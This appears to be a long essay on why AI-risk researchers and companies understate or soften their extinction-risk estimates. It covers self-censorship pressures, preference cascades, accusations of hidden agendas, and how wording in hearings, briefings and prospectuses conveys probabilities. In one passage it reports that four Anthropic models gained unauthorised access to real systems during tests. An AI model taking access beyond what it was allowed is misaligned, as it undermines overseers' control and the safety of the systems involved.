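These estimates show that some insiders will state high numbers on camera, and Nanda did so while DeepMind was paying him. He said in Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk, and that the companies would keep building these systems without him. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to distrust her because a laboratory pays her. An employee might play down a danger to protect her company, but she might also play it up because her job is to study it.

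The interviews can't show how common such views are. According to SMARTmania, Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and that safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews but published only 12 at first.

Jeffrey Ladish, the only participant from Anthropic, had already left the company and has since been Palisade's executive director, so his participation is little evidence of whether current Anthropic staff feel free to speak. Few current employees take part in such projects, and Zvi thinks this is because their companies discourage them. But we would also expect few to take part if Palisade knew more former employees than current ones, or if current employees were busy.

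### OpenAI's subpoenas

A company can also pressure critics it doesn't employ. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents or testify) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that OpenAI asked for their communications about Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. It also asked one of them, Encode, about its support for SB 53, California's law on AI safety disclosures.

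Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure, and several organisations had opposed the same plan. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said this raised "transparency questions about who was funding them and whether there was any coordination". That is a plausible reason to question Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit, but a less obvious reason to ask about SB 53, which was a separate matter.

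Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a safety nonprofit that received no subpoena, thought OpenAI wanted to silence its critics. He said the company seemed to believe in a conspiracy led by Musk, although many people in AI safety also criticise Musk's AI company. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, objected in public too. He wrote that the subpoenas didn't "seem great", and that he might be risking his whole career by saying so.

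The subpoenas probably frightened people, whatever OpenAI intended. Many nonprofit leaders who spoke to Zeff that week asked him not to name them, to protect their groups from retaliation. But David Sacks accused Anthropic of fearmongering the same week, so we can't separate the effect of his accusation from that of the subpoenas. The leaders were also afraid to criticise powerful people, and none is known to have changed a risk estimate.

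### Donors and labels

A few donors fund much of the work on AI risk, so they could discourage statements they dislike. This doesn't show that they do, or which statements they would discourage. A donor who wants access to Republican offices might prefer that Ruth say less about extinction, while one who fears extinction might want her to say more. Useful evidence would include a grant agreement with rules on public statements, or a case in which a grantee lost funding after making a public statement. Ruth may also guess what a donor wants and adjust her language without being asked, which would leave no document to find.

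The evidence that researchers fear being called doomers is more direct, because people describe this fear as a reason for saying less. Connor Leahy, who now directs ControlAI's work in the United States, told the *New York Times* that people had long avoided the subject because they were "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist, too extreme", in an interview that appears in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Leahy isn't a neutral witness, since he campaigns for blunt warnings and since 2023 has accused researchers of hiding their views. Coxon made a similar claim about unnamed executives.

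The table separates the evidence that each pressure exists from the evidence that it lowers stated estimates.

| Pressure | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it lowers stated estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on criticising an employer | Strong: people have published the terms | Weak: the terms don't cover estimates |
| Informal discouragement at work | Mixed: some staff speak very freely | Weak: mostly claims by outsiders |
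| Subpoenas | Strong: OpenAI explained why it sent them | Weak: the fear was about criticising OpenAI |
| Donors' wishes | Weak: donors have power, but their wishes are unclear | None beyond suspicion |
| Fear of the "doomer" label | Strong: officials use the label to attack people | Moderate: several people describe the effect, but most have a side |

### Preference falsification and the threshold example

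The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's views in public because of social or political pressure. He used the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Many people disliked their governments but pretended to support them, so each underestimated how many others felt the same. When a few protested safely, others joined, and the apparent support quickly vanished.

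People can soften their estimates without this kind of pressure. Ruth might say "some risk" because she thinks it will win votes, even if nobody would punish her for saying 20%. If she says it because her colleagues would otherwise shun her, she is falsifying her view in Kuran's sense.

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that whether a crowd riots can depend on one person. His reasoning applies equally well to 100 researchers deciding whether to speak. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before she will. One researcher has a threshold of 0, the next has 1, and so on up to 99.

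The person with threshold 0 speaks first, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to speak. That makes two, so the person with threshold 2 joins in, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first person would still speak, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two people to speak, so the other 99 would stay silent.

These groups would look almost identical in a survey, because their average thresholds are 49.5 and 49.51. But an outsider would see a whole field speaking out in the first case and one eccentric in the second. He might conclude that the second group is far less worried, even though everyone in both groups could privately give the same p(doom).

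The silent group could also start speaking suddenly, without any new evidence about AI. Suppose a researcher with a threshold of 50 quits for personal reasons and decides to speak anyway. Two people have now spoken, so the two with threshold 2 join them. That makes four, which is enough for the people with thresholds 3 and 4, and the process continues until everyone has spoken.

In Granovetter's model, people can see who has spoken. An anonymous interview may inform the public, but it does less to reassure a colleague, who can't see whether the speaker was punished for speaking.

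### Did people speak up or change their minds?

Some of the people who spoke out in September 2026 seem to belong to Granovetter's first group. After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," and added that it was "just public-facing now". Another wrote that he "took the group chat public". Hubinger gave his estimate the same day. That week, Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called for companies to slow down, and on Friday Kirsch posted his warning. Leahy called it "a bit of a dam break", and Zvi described it as a preference cascade, in which each person who speaks makes it easier for the next.

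But the employees wrote those messages after the resignation, and people often remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they were. Chat messages from before July that gave the same estimates would be much stronger evidence. The July letter from 1,300 employees of AI companies also shows that the earlier silence was far from complete.

Other people had changed their minds. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, who wrote, "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast," and added that he wasn't sure. He posted this a few hours before Coxon resigned, so he can't have been following Coxon's example. Coxon told the *New York Times* that his decision was "mostly a gradual emotional thing" and that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made him more concerned.

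The attack probably gave researchers new evidence that companies could lose control of their systems. It probably also made the fear sound less foolish, which would have lowered people's thresholds for speaking out. But the attack became public in July, and the burst of personal statements came in the second week of September. If the attack had simply changed everyone's mind, we would expect more of those statements in July and August. The timing suggests that many people were waiting for someone else to go first, even if they had become more worried over the summer.

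Nobody can say what share of the speakers belonged to each group. A legislator who wants to know whether AI has become more dangerous should give more weight to people like Aidan Clark, because their views have changed. Someone who only repeats in public what she said privately in 2024 adds no new information about AI, though she does show that the earlier public statements were a poor guide to what researchers thought.

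### How to measure self-censorship

The simplest way to measure the pressure to sound moderate is to ask the same people the same question twice, once under their names and once anonymously. If 50 researchers give an average p(doom) of 8% under their names and 15% anonymously, the pressure lowers their public estimates by about seven percentage points. Whoever runs the survey should leave a few weeks between the two questions and vary which comes first, since people like to stay consistent with an answer they remember.

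AI Impacts has collected something close to the anonymous answers needed to compare what researchers say privately and publicly, but it has no matching answers from the same people under their names. AIWI has designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at six AI companies, including questions about barriers to speaking up. All the questions are optional, and respondents don't have to say where they work. This protects them, but it also prevents anyone from comparing their answers with their public statements.

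Researchers could also use a list experiment, which hides each person's answer even from the people running the survey. They show half the respondents three harmless statements, such as "I have worked in more than one country", and ask only how many are true. The other half see the same three plus the sensitive statement "I think AI is more likely than not to cause human extinction." If the first group's average is 1.4 and the second's is 1.6, about 20% of the second group agreed with the sensitive statement. If only 5% agree when asked by name, the other 15% may be hiding their view.

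List experiments need many people, however. With 200 in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way, so the true figure behind the 20% in this example could be zero. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 3,000 people in each group, more than most laboratories could supply. Nobody seems to have published a list experiment on AI researchers' risk estimates, though a small or obscure one may exist.

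The third method is to compare what people say before and after leaving a job. For AI researchers, the only evidence of this kind is individual stories. Before the Palisade interviews came out, Irving, who no longer worked for a laboratory, told Tom Reed that fewer than ten people could agree to slow AI development and that none of the laboratories' chief executives wanted to hear about stopping alone. To learn whether leaving had freed him to speak, we would need to know what he said when he held the same beliefs and still worked for a laboratory.

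Many people also leave when they become more worried, so a fair comparison would include colleagues who stayed. Suppose the leavers' average stated estimate rises from 5% to 20% over a year, while that of similar colleagues who stayed rises from 5% to 12%. The news may explain seven percentage points of the leavers' increase, and the other eight would come from the change of job and whatever made them quit. People who left because of a layoff or a partner's new job would better show the effect of changing jobs, since neither reason has anything to do with their views on AI.

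Researchers can also keep quiet about low estimates. A junior employee at an AI safety organisation who privately puts the risk at 1% may not want to tell a boss who says 50%. *Prestige Tax*, a post on an effective altruism forum, asks junior and mid-level staff at such organisations to report anonymously what they hold back and why, including technical disagreements. Any study of lab employees should be paired with a study of staff at safety organisations, because otherwise it will only cover people whose private estimates are higher than their public ones.

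## When careful framing is taken for a hidden agenda

Outsiders who notice that a researcher is holding something back can't tell why. She may fear ridicule or her employer, but a suspicious listener may decide that she is hiding a plan. Softening her estimate then damages the credibility it was meant to protect. People have accused AI safety advocates of hidden agendas since at least 2023, sometimes with decent evidence, but they have also accused people who spoke bluntly.

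### The fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It described more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks while Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist funder, paid their salaries. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created the year before. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The law allows such funding, and other groups, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows.

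Horizon's director said that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and didn't select people for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said there that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included this wording when Politico checked.

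David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, thought using Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the programme's ties to its funder. He wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

Horizon hadn't hidden much. Politico used Horizon's own website to find out where many of the fellows worked. But the director didn't answer when the reporter asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy wouldn't say how much it had spent on fellows since its first grant of nearly $3 million. These refusals made a legal and partly public arrangement look like a secret. None of the critics in the article showed that a fellow had misled a senator about AI risk.

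The story became more sinister as others retold it. Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", and the Daily Caller News Foundation added that the billionaire behind it was "left-wing".

Politico also obtained an email from Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, about a proposal to require licences for advanced AI. Alstott said he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". Politico's reporter treated the email as an example of hidden influence. RAND said the proposal wasn't final, which is an ordinary reason for keeping a draft private. Five months later, Alstott spoke frankly about existential risk in public testimony to a Senate panel. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the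 fright that exists in my soul".

### SB 1047

Opponents of a bill can guess at a motive that its text leaves out. California's SB 1047 used the term "critical harms", but opponents still called it a doomer bill. They had some reason to, since Nate Soares had advised the drafters.

The wording may not have been evasive. A law has to describe harms that a court can recognise, and there would be no courts to hear a case after human extinction.

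Mild wording didn't protect the bill from false claims either. According to Zeff, some venture capital firms spread a rumour that it would send startup founders to jail, and the Brookings Institution called this one of many "misrepresentations" of the bill. If the bill had named extinction, Governor Newsom might still have vetoed it, but its opponents couldn't have claimed to have uncovered the drafters' fears.

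### Humans First

In March 2026 David Sacks called Humans First, a group that campaigns for AI rules among Trump's supporters, a "censorship power play". He shared the commentator Jordan Schachtel's article "Built to Deceive", which claimed that effective altruists had infiltrated the right.

Effective altruists had been involved in the group's origins, but one member, who described himself as both an effective altruist and a political conservative, said Sacks was misrepresenting the campaign. If some members are sincerely both, their conservatism isn't a disguise. A Trump supporter who joined because the group sounded like him might still feel deceived if he first heard about its origins from Sacks.

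The same member had earlier spoken of a "prayer" for AI developers in an interview on Steve Bannon's show. A reader warned him that the show's audience would probably take this literally, and would suspect he was pretending once they learned he wasn't religious. The reader thought he should say openly that he wasn't religious and hope viewers would accept him as an outsider who understood them. The member replied that even an agnostic may pray when facing extinction, and that he was already an insider on the right. He may well have been sincere, but viewers who later learned he wasn't religious wouldn't know that.

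### Frank speakers face the same accusation

In the autumn of 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had earlier hesitated to give dramatic warnings, gave a speech about his fears at a conference in Berkeley, and in October it spread widely as an essay. Sacks responded that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Regulatory capture means that companies get rules to serve their own interests instead of the public's. Sacks thought Anthropic wanted laws that would burden smaller startups with paperwork.

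Zeff heard the speech and thought it sounded genuine, and that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't involve making an enemy of the federal government. SB 53, which Anthropic had just supported, applied to large AI companies, so supporting it would be an odd way to burden small ones. In 2023, Clark had also opposed licensing AI developers, one of the more obvious ways to keep competitors out, because it looked "like picking winners".

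Anthropic also drew suspicion when it reported an actual incident. After the company said that attackers had used AI to carry out a cyberattack with almost no human oversight, Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. Yann LeCun of Meta, which had released its own open models, then accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare people into rules that would shut out open models.

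Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, suspects Clark of nearly the opposite. Samin claims that Clark talks about alignment in public but sounds much like OpenAI's lobbyists on existential risk when he meets officials. He gives no record of such a meeting and tells readers to ask for themselves. His account is hard to reconcile with Sacks's, because if Clark wanted to frighten governments into protecting his company, he would have good reason to sound alarming in private with officials.

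Jacob Coxon was blunter than Clark and met the same suspicion. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power* points out that the *Wall Street Journal* published its story about his resignation 18 minutes before he announced it. Three advocates shared his post within 15 minutes, including Peter Wildeford, who had popularised the idea of weirdness points. Two of the three worked for groups with grants from a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic. The article concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post. The timing suggests that Coxon or someone close to him briefed the newspaper in advance, as people who resign publicly often do, but it has no bearing on whether he believed what he wrote.

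### The accusers' own funding and coordination

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston looked for similar connections among the accusers. He used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and sort them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". Each became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

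Many of the accounts had ties to the AI industry or the White House. They included the super PAC network Leading the Future; the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of the industry's political advocacy; and the *All-In* podcast. Others had no known industry ties, and a few were on the left. Johnston accepts that AI safety groups are also well funded and deserve scepticism, but he thinks the accusation of a concerted campaign fits the accusers equally well.

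Johnston published this in Model Republic, a newsletter that is a party to the dispute and defends the people under attack. He searched for accounts promoting these attacks, so his figures can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry. Even critics who had never spoken to each other would have posted more the week Coxon resigned. A burst of hostile posts is no more proof that Coxon's critics were following orders than three quick posts are proof that his supporters were. The funding ties are better evidence and give a reader reason to ask who benefits from the attacks, but Ruth can't answer a question about her own donors by talking about Andreessen Horowitz.

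### The MisAnthropic Statement

In November 2026 safety advocates themselves accused Anthropic of a hidden agenda. On the 18th, the day before the company's shares began trading, they and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories wrote that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that can improve itself, and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company".

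*Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (The National, 2026) reports that at least 80 people signed the petition, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Soares. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, also signed, though he wants AI to advance faster. These signatories disagree about whether AI is likely to kill anyone, but they agreed that Anthropic's warnings didn't match its conduct.

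The table compares their accusations with the company's record, as described in Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) and Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*

| Accusation | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| It "quietly" weakened its safety pledges | In February 2026 it dropped its promise to hold back development on its own if it lacked certain safeguards. It published the new policy and explained it in an interview. |
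| It lobbied for "self-serving regulation" | It proposed changes to SB 1047 and said the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but never formally supported the bill. It did support SB 53. |
| It is racing to build self-improving AI first | In its share filing, it described a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude model helps build the next, and presented this as a possible competitive advantage. |

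Anthropic did weaken its pledge, though saying it did so "quietly" seems unfair. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune (2026). People can reasonably agree with him. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and people who trusted the pledge would have been better served by hearing about this condition then.

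The accusation about lobbying is harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that released the Statement, says that Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists rules that would limit its plans. Critics found more to object to in a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a small number of congressional offices and that leaked in September. The bill would have replaced parts of state AI law with federal rules. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the draft "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law". Zvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people who circulate a bill are showing what they are asking for. Lobbyists commonly ask for less than they want, but anyone who already doubted Anthropic could conclude that the private draft was its real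 position and that its public essays were for show.

Tegmark said that the company's leaders warn of extinction "in public" but "in private" boast to investors about self-improving AI. A share filing is public, so anyone who read it alongside the warnings could see at least part of this contradiction. In September, City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* had similarly set the company's reassurance beside Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. Hubinger had said that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence. The reassurance and the estimate could therefore both be true, but the estimate would have surprised an investor who had heard only the reassurance.

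The accusers had some disclosure problems of their own. The Statement doesn't say who wrote it. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says only that the nonprofit "joined" the coalition. One signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Gizmodo that some organisations agreed in private but wouldn't say so publicly by signing, because they feared losing funding or damaging relationships.

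Anthropic didn't immediately respond to The National. The company's share sale raised $81.3 billion, so the Statement evidently didn't deter many investors, though most had probably decided before it appeared.

### Can anyone disprove a hidden agenda?

In October Dario Amodei had replied at length to similar criticism from Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that promotes AI laws. He listed things Anthropic had done to its own disadvantage, such as delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and fighting the Pentagon, and pointed out that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi didn't think any of these decisions was a scheme, but he thought other considerations had forced several of them.

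Schachtel's newsletter, Dossier, read safety advocates' mild statements as hiding an agenda and their blunt ones as revealing it. In September it told readers that advocates had posed as "mere neutral experts" while "quietly advancing a hyper political project", and that the call to slow down had exposed them. It also described Amodei and the safety advocates as allies who wanted a cartel. The MisAnthropic Statement should have raised doubts about this, because some of those supposed allies were now attacking Amodei. The Center for AI Safety had even received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. In November Dossier concluded that two factions of "doomers" both wanted to take power away from ordinary people.

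A consistent listener can't become more suspicious whatever Ruth does. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 30% chance that she has a hidden agenda. He also thinks that 60% of people with a hidden agenda would talk openly about extinction, compared with 40% of sincere people. If she talks about it openly, his estimate should rise to:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 39%

If she doesn't mention extinction, his estimate should fall to 22%. If he thinks both kinds of people are equally likely to mention it, his estimate should stay at 30% whether she does or not. He would be wrong to raise it in both cases.

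Ruth can't make a hostile senator reason like this. But the sum shows that she could help persuade a fair one by acting in ways he would expect more often from sincere people than from schemers. Talking about extinction may not qualify, because a company could do it for attention. Publishing information that her opponents can use against her is more convincing, since a schemer would want to keep it hidden.

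A witness can also answer some accusations with a document. The senator can read the grant agreement if he thinks a donor dictates her testimony, or compare the texts if he thinks she tells reporters something different. He can't inspect her motives, so she shouldn't expect to win an argument about them.

### Three ways to leave less to uncover

Ruth should name her funders before anyone asks. One model is *A big week for AI denialism*, in the technology newsletter Platformer, which opens by disclosing that the columnist's fiancé works at Anthropic and saying where to find a full ethics disclosure. Ruth could begin her testimony, "About 60% of my institute's money comes from a foundation that wants stricter AI laws. It hasn't seen this statement." Giving the percentage would settle the question that Horizon's director left open. If the money passes through another nonprofit, she should also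 name the original donor, because Skaggs thought people were masking that link.

She should also state her full view once, in public and with a date. The 2023 extinction statement partly did this for the hundreds of people who signed it. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, so nobody can plausibly say the signatories hid their concern about extinction. But the statement gave no probabilities. Ruth could post a page with her 20% estimate, the event, the date and the conditions, along with the laws she would ultimately like to see. In a hearing about hacking, she could then mention the page in one sentence and return to hacking.

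The third practice is to use one text for every audience. Ruth can give a senator's aide the same two pages she gives a reporter, and spend the meeting on the part that matters most to the aide. Negotiations sometimes require private drafts, but she can write each one as if it will leak. If Anthropic's draft bill had opened with "This is less than we think is needed, and here is the rest", its critics could still have disliked the terms, but Cimino wouldn't have had to explain afterwards that the company wanted more.

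There is little evidence about how well these practices work. Sacks criticised Clark despite his openness, and the MisAnthropic Statement's signatories used Anthropic's own published policy against it. The most encouraging sign is that Dossier, when it attacked Soares's institute and ControlAI in November, described them as "out in the open" and mostly criticised what they had published, such as plans to monitor AI chips and prohibit superintelligence. Schachtel called these plans tyrannical, but Ruth could at least debate that with a senator, because both could read the plans.

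Researchers could test disclosure by extending the proposed experiment on Ruth's testimony. In one new version, she would name her main donor at the start. In another, she would not mention the donor, and participants would learn of the funding from a news story a few weeks later. If participants trusted her more at the end of the first version, disclosure would have protected her. At Social Change Lab's recruitment costs, this would add about $6,600 with 400 people in each group.

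## Choosing the words for a hearing, a briefing or an interview

A speaker who has published her full view still needs a one-sentence answer ready when a senator asks about it. The best wording depends on how long she has, whether anyone can ask a second question, who edits her words, and the legal consequences of leaving things out. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have each described the danger of AI in more than one setting, and their wording varied a great deal.

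### Altman in the Senate

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

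CNN (2023) quotes Altman as saying that there would be an impact on jobs, but that he was "very optimistic about how great the jobs of the future will be". The Decoder noted that he didn't seem to want to answer as he had before.

The witness may have meant what he said about jobs, but he let a senator go on misreading a sentence he had written about human survival. He could have corrected the senator in about three seconds by saying, "I meant extinction, Senator, though jobs matter too."

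Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, later told the senators that Altman had never named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and added that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". A listener could still have taken this to mean mass unemployment. Two weeks later Altman signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.

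American law gives a witness little reason to clear up such a misunderstanding. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled on the case of Samuel Bronston, a film producer. A lawyer had asked him under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had once had one, without mentioning that he had had one too. The court held that a true answer isn't perjury even if it misleads, because the questioner can ask again.

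### The Security Council

Amodei and Altman spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Amodei said AI, if "managed poorly", "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". A year earlier he had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which covered existential threats, severe misuse and the destabilising of society, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. The two statements are consistent, but a risk is already only a chance of harm, so "could be a risk" means only that there may be a chance of harm, which, like "not zero", fits almost any estimate.

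Altman was more specific about how things might go wrong. The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”* reports that he said "we could lose control of the future to AI" and explained that it might move too fast for people to follow or intervene. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) adds that he warned against both "blind optimism" and "doomerism" and promised a "middle path". He gave no number either, so the ambassadors couldn't tell where he stood between the two.

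The Council needs states to agree, which favours mild wording and small requests. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested "narrow" agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Stating a probability of extinction would have added little to that request. Even so, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, complained at the same meeting about "fear-based narratives".

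The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments couldn't ignore the two executives "because they are right". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global institutions. Trump had rejected global control of AI the day before, so the United States would probably have given the same reply to stronger or weaker wording.

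### A scientific assessment

Yoshua Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026. They needed a text that people with very different views could accept, so they describe the disagreement about loss of control and give no probability of their own. In the first edition, a year earlier, they had written that some experts find loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe.

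This is honest about the field, and more careful than Bengio's own words at the UN. But "some" could mean three people or three hundred. A legislator who reads that some experts find the danger implausible and some find it likely can side with whichever group he already agreed with. Survey results would help him, such as the finding that about half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

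### Anthropic's prospectus

US securities law is stricter than perjury law. Investors can sue a company over a false statement in its share prospectus, or over an important omission that makes the rest misleading. Companies therefore list nearly everything that might go wrong. Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October 2026 filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

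In the best-known sentence of its prospectus, Anthropic says that concerns have been raised "both within our organization" and by researchers, regulators and others that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people build and run it without appropriate safeguards. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) prints the sentence in full.

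The passive voice hides who is worried. An investor who read only the passive sentence would learn that somebody at Anthropic was concerned, but not that it was Amodei, the chief executive, or how concerned he was. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that he puts his own p(doom) at between 10% and 25%. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot".

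But Anthropic did disclose facts that a company would normally prefer to keep quiet. Mills reports that it admitted four of its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that it also told investors its views on safety could bring "political backlash". The threat of lawsuits seems to be good at getting companies to disclose incidents, which investors can check. It is less effective at getting them to disclose probabilities, since nobody could easily prove that "could pose existential risks" understated anything.

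### What happens when words replace numbers

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent of the CIA what this meant, and Kent said about 65%. The official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

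Kent proposed fixed meanings for such words in a 1964 essay. Several organisations, including the IPCC, have since adopted their own scales. The table shows what each would call a 10% chance of human extinction.

| Scale | Term for a 10% chance | Range it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kent | "Almost certainly not" | About 2–12% |
| IPCC | "Very unlikely" | 0–10% |
| US intelligence agencies | "Very unlikely" | 5–20% |
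| British intelligence | "Highly unlikely" | 10–20% |

All four terms sound like reasons to stop worrying. That is reasonable for most subjects. A 10% chance of rain, for example, can be ignored. But when the subject is extinction, listeners also need to consider what is at stake, and these terms may lead them to dismiss the risk before they do.

Readers don't closely follow official definitions of probability terms such as "likely". In a 2009 experiment, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the authors meant. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC had defined, even when they could consult its scale. Their interpretations also depended on what they already believed about climate change. A 2014 study in 24 countries and 17 languages also found the shift towards 50%. Readers'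 interpretations matched the definitions more closely when the numerical range appeared next to the term in the sentence.

A legislator who reads that extinction is "very unlikely" may imagine a chance higher than 10%. The phrase would then overstate the risk, but he may still do less about it, because words also direct attention. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun described a medical treatment either as having "some possibility" of working or as "quite uncertain" to work. People thought the two phrases meant similar odds, but they were much more willing to recommend the treatment after reading the first. "Unlikely" makes people think about extinction not happening, whatever probability they take the word to mean.

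By contrast, "a real possibility", which Carl Sagan used about extinction in *Parade*, directs attention to the disaster. Some of Kent's colleagues attached high numbers to a similar phrase, and British intelligence analysts have used "realistic possibility" for 40 to 50%. An official trained on that scale could easily hear at least 40% when the speaker meant 10%.

### One belief in three settings

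Marta thinks there is a 9% chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2040. She got this estimate by multiplying three rough guesses, and she is so unsure of it that new arguments could move her to 2% or 25%. The table lists nine ways she could say this.

| Setting | Full version | Short but honest | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | "I think there's about a 9% chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2040, if governments carry on roughly as they are. That's a judgement, and I can't prove it. I could end up at 2% or at 25%." | "About 9% by 2040, but that's a rough judgement." | "There's a lot of uncertainty, Senator, but I think we'll most likely be fine." |
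| Written briefing | "I estimate a 9% probability that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2040 under current policy (plausible range 2–25%, low confidence). This is a personal judgement, because no past cases exist to calculate it from." | "Human extinction from AI by 2040 is very unlikely (about 9%, low confidence)." | "Human extinction from AI by 2040 is very unlikely." |
| Broadcast | "My rough guess is a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone by 2040. It probably won't happen, but that's far too high, and governments could bring it down." | "My rough guess is one in ten that AI kills everyone by 2040." | "There's a real possibility that none of us will be here in 2040." |

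Marta's answer at the hearing, "I think we'll most likely be fine," is true, because she thinks there is a 91% chance that AI won't have killed everyone by 2040. But it is misleading, because the senator asked about the worst outcome and she told him about the most likely one. He would feel deceived if he later heard her 9% estimate. She could fix this by adding "but I'd put about 9% on everyone being dead by 2040."

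In the briefing, the short version of Marta's estimate gives the number in brackets, and the misleading version omits it. Both use "very unlikely" as the IPCC defines it, but without the number, the term puts her estimate in the same category as a one-in-a-million asteroid strike. She should also keep the number in the same sentence as the claim, because an aide who copies one line into a memo will probably leave out a footnote.

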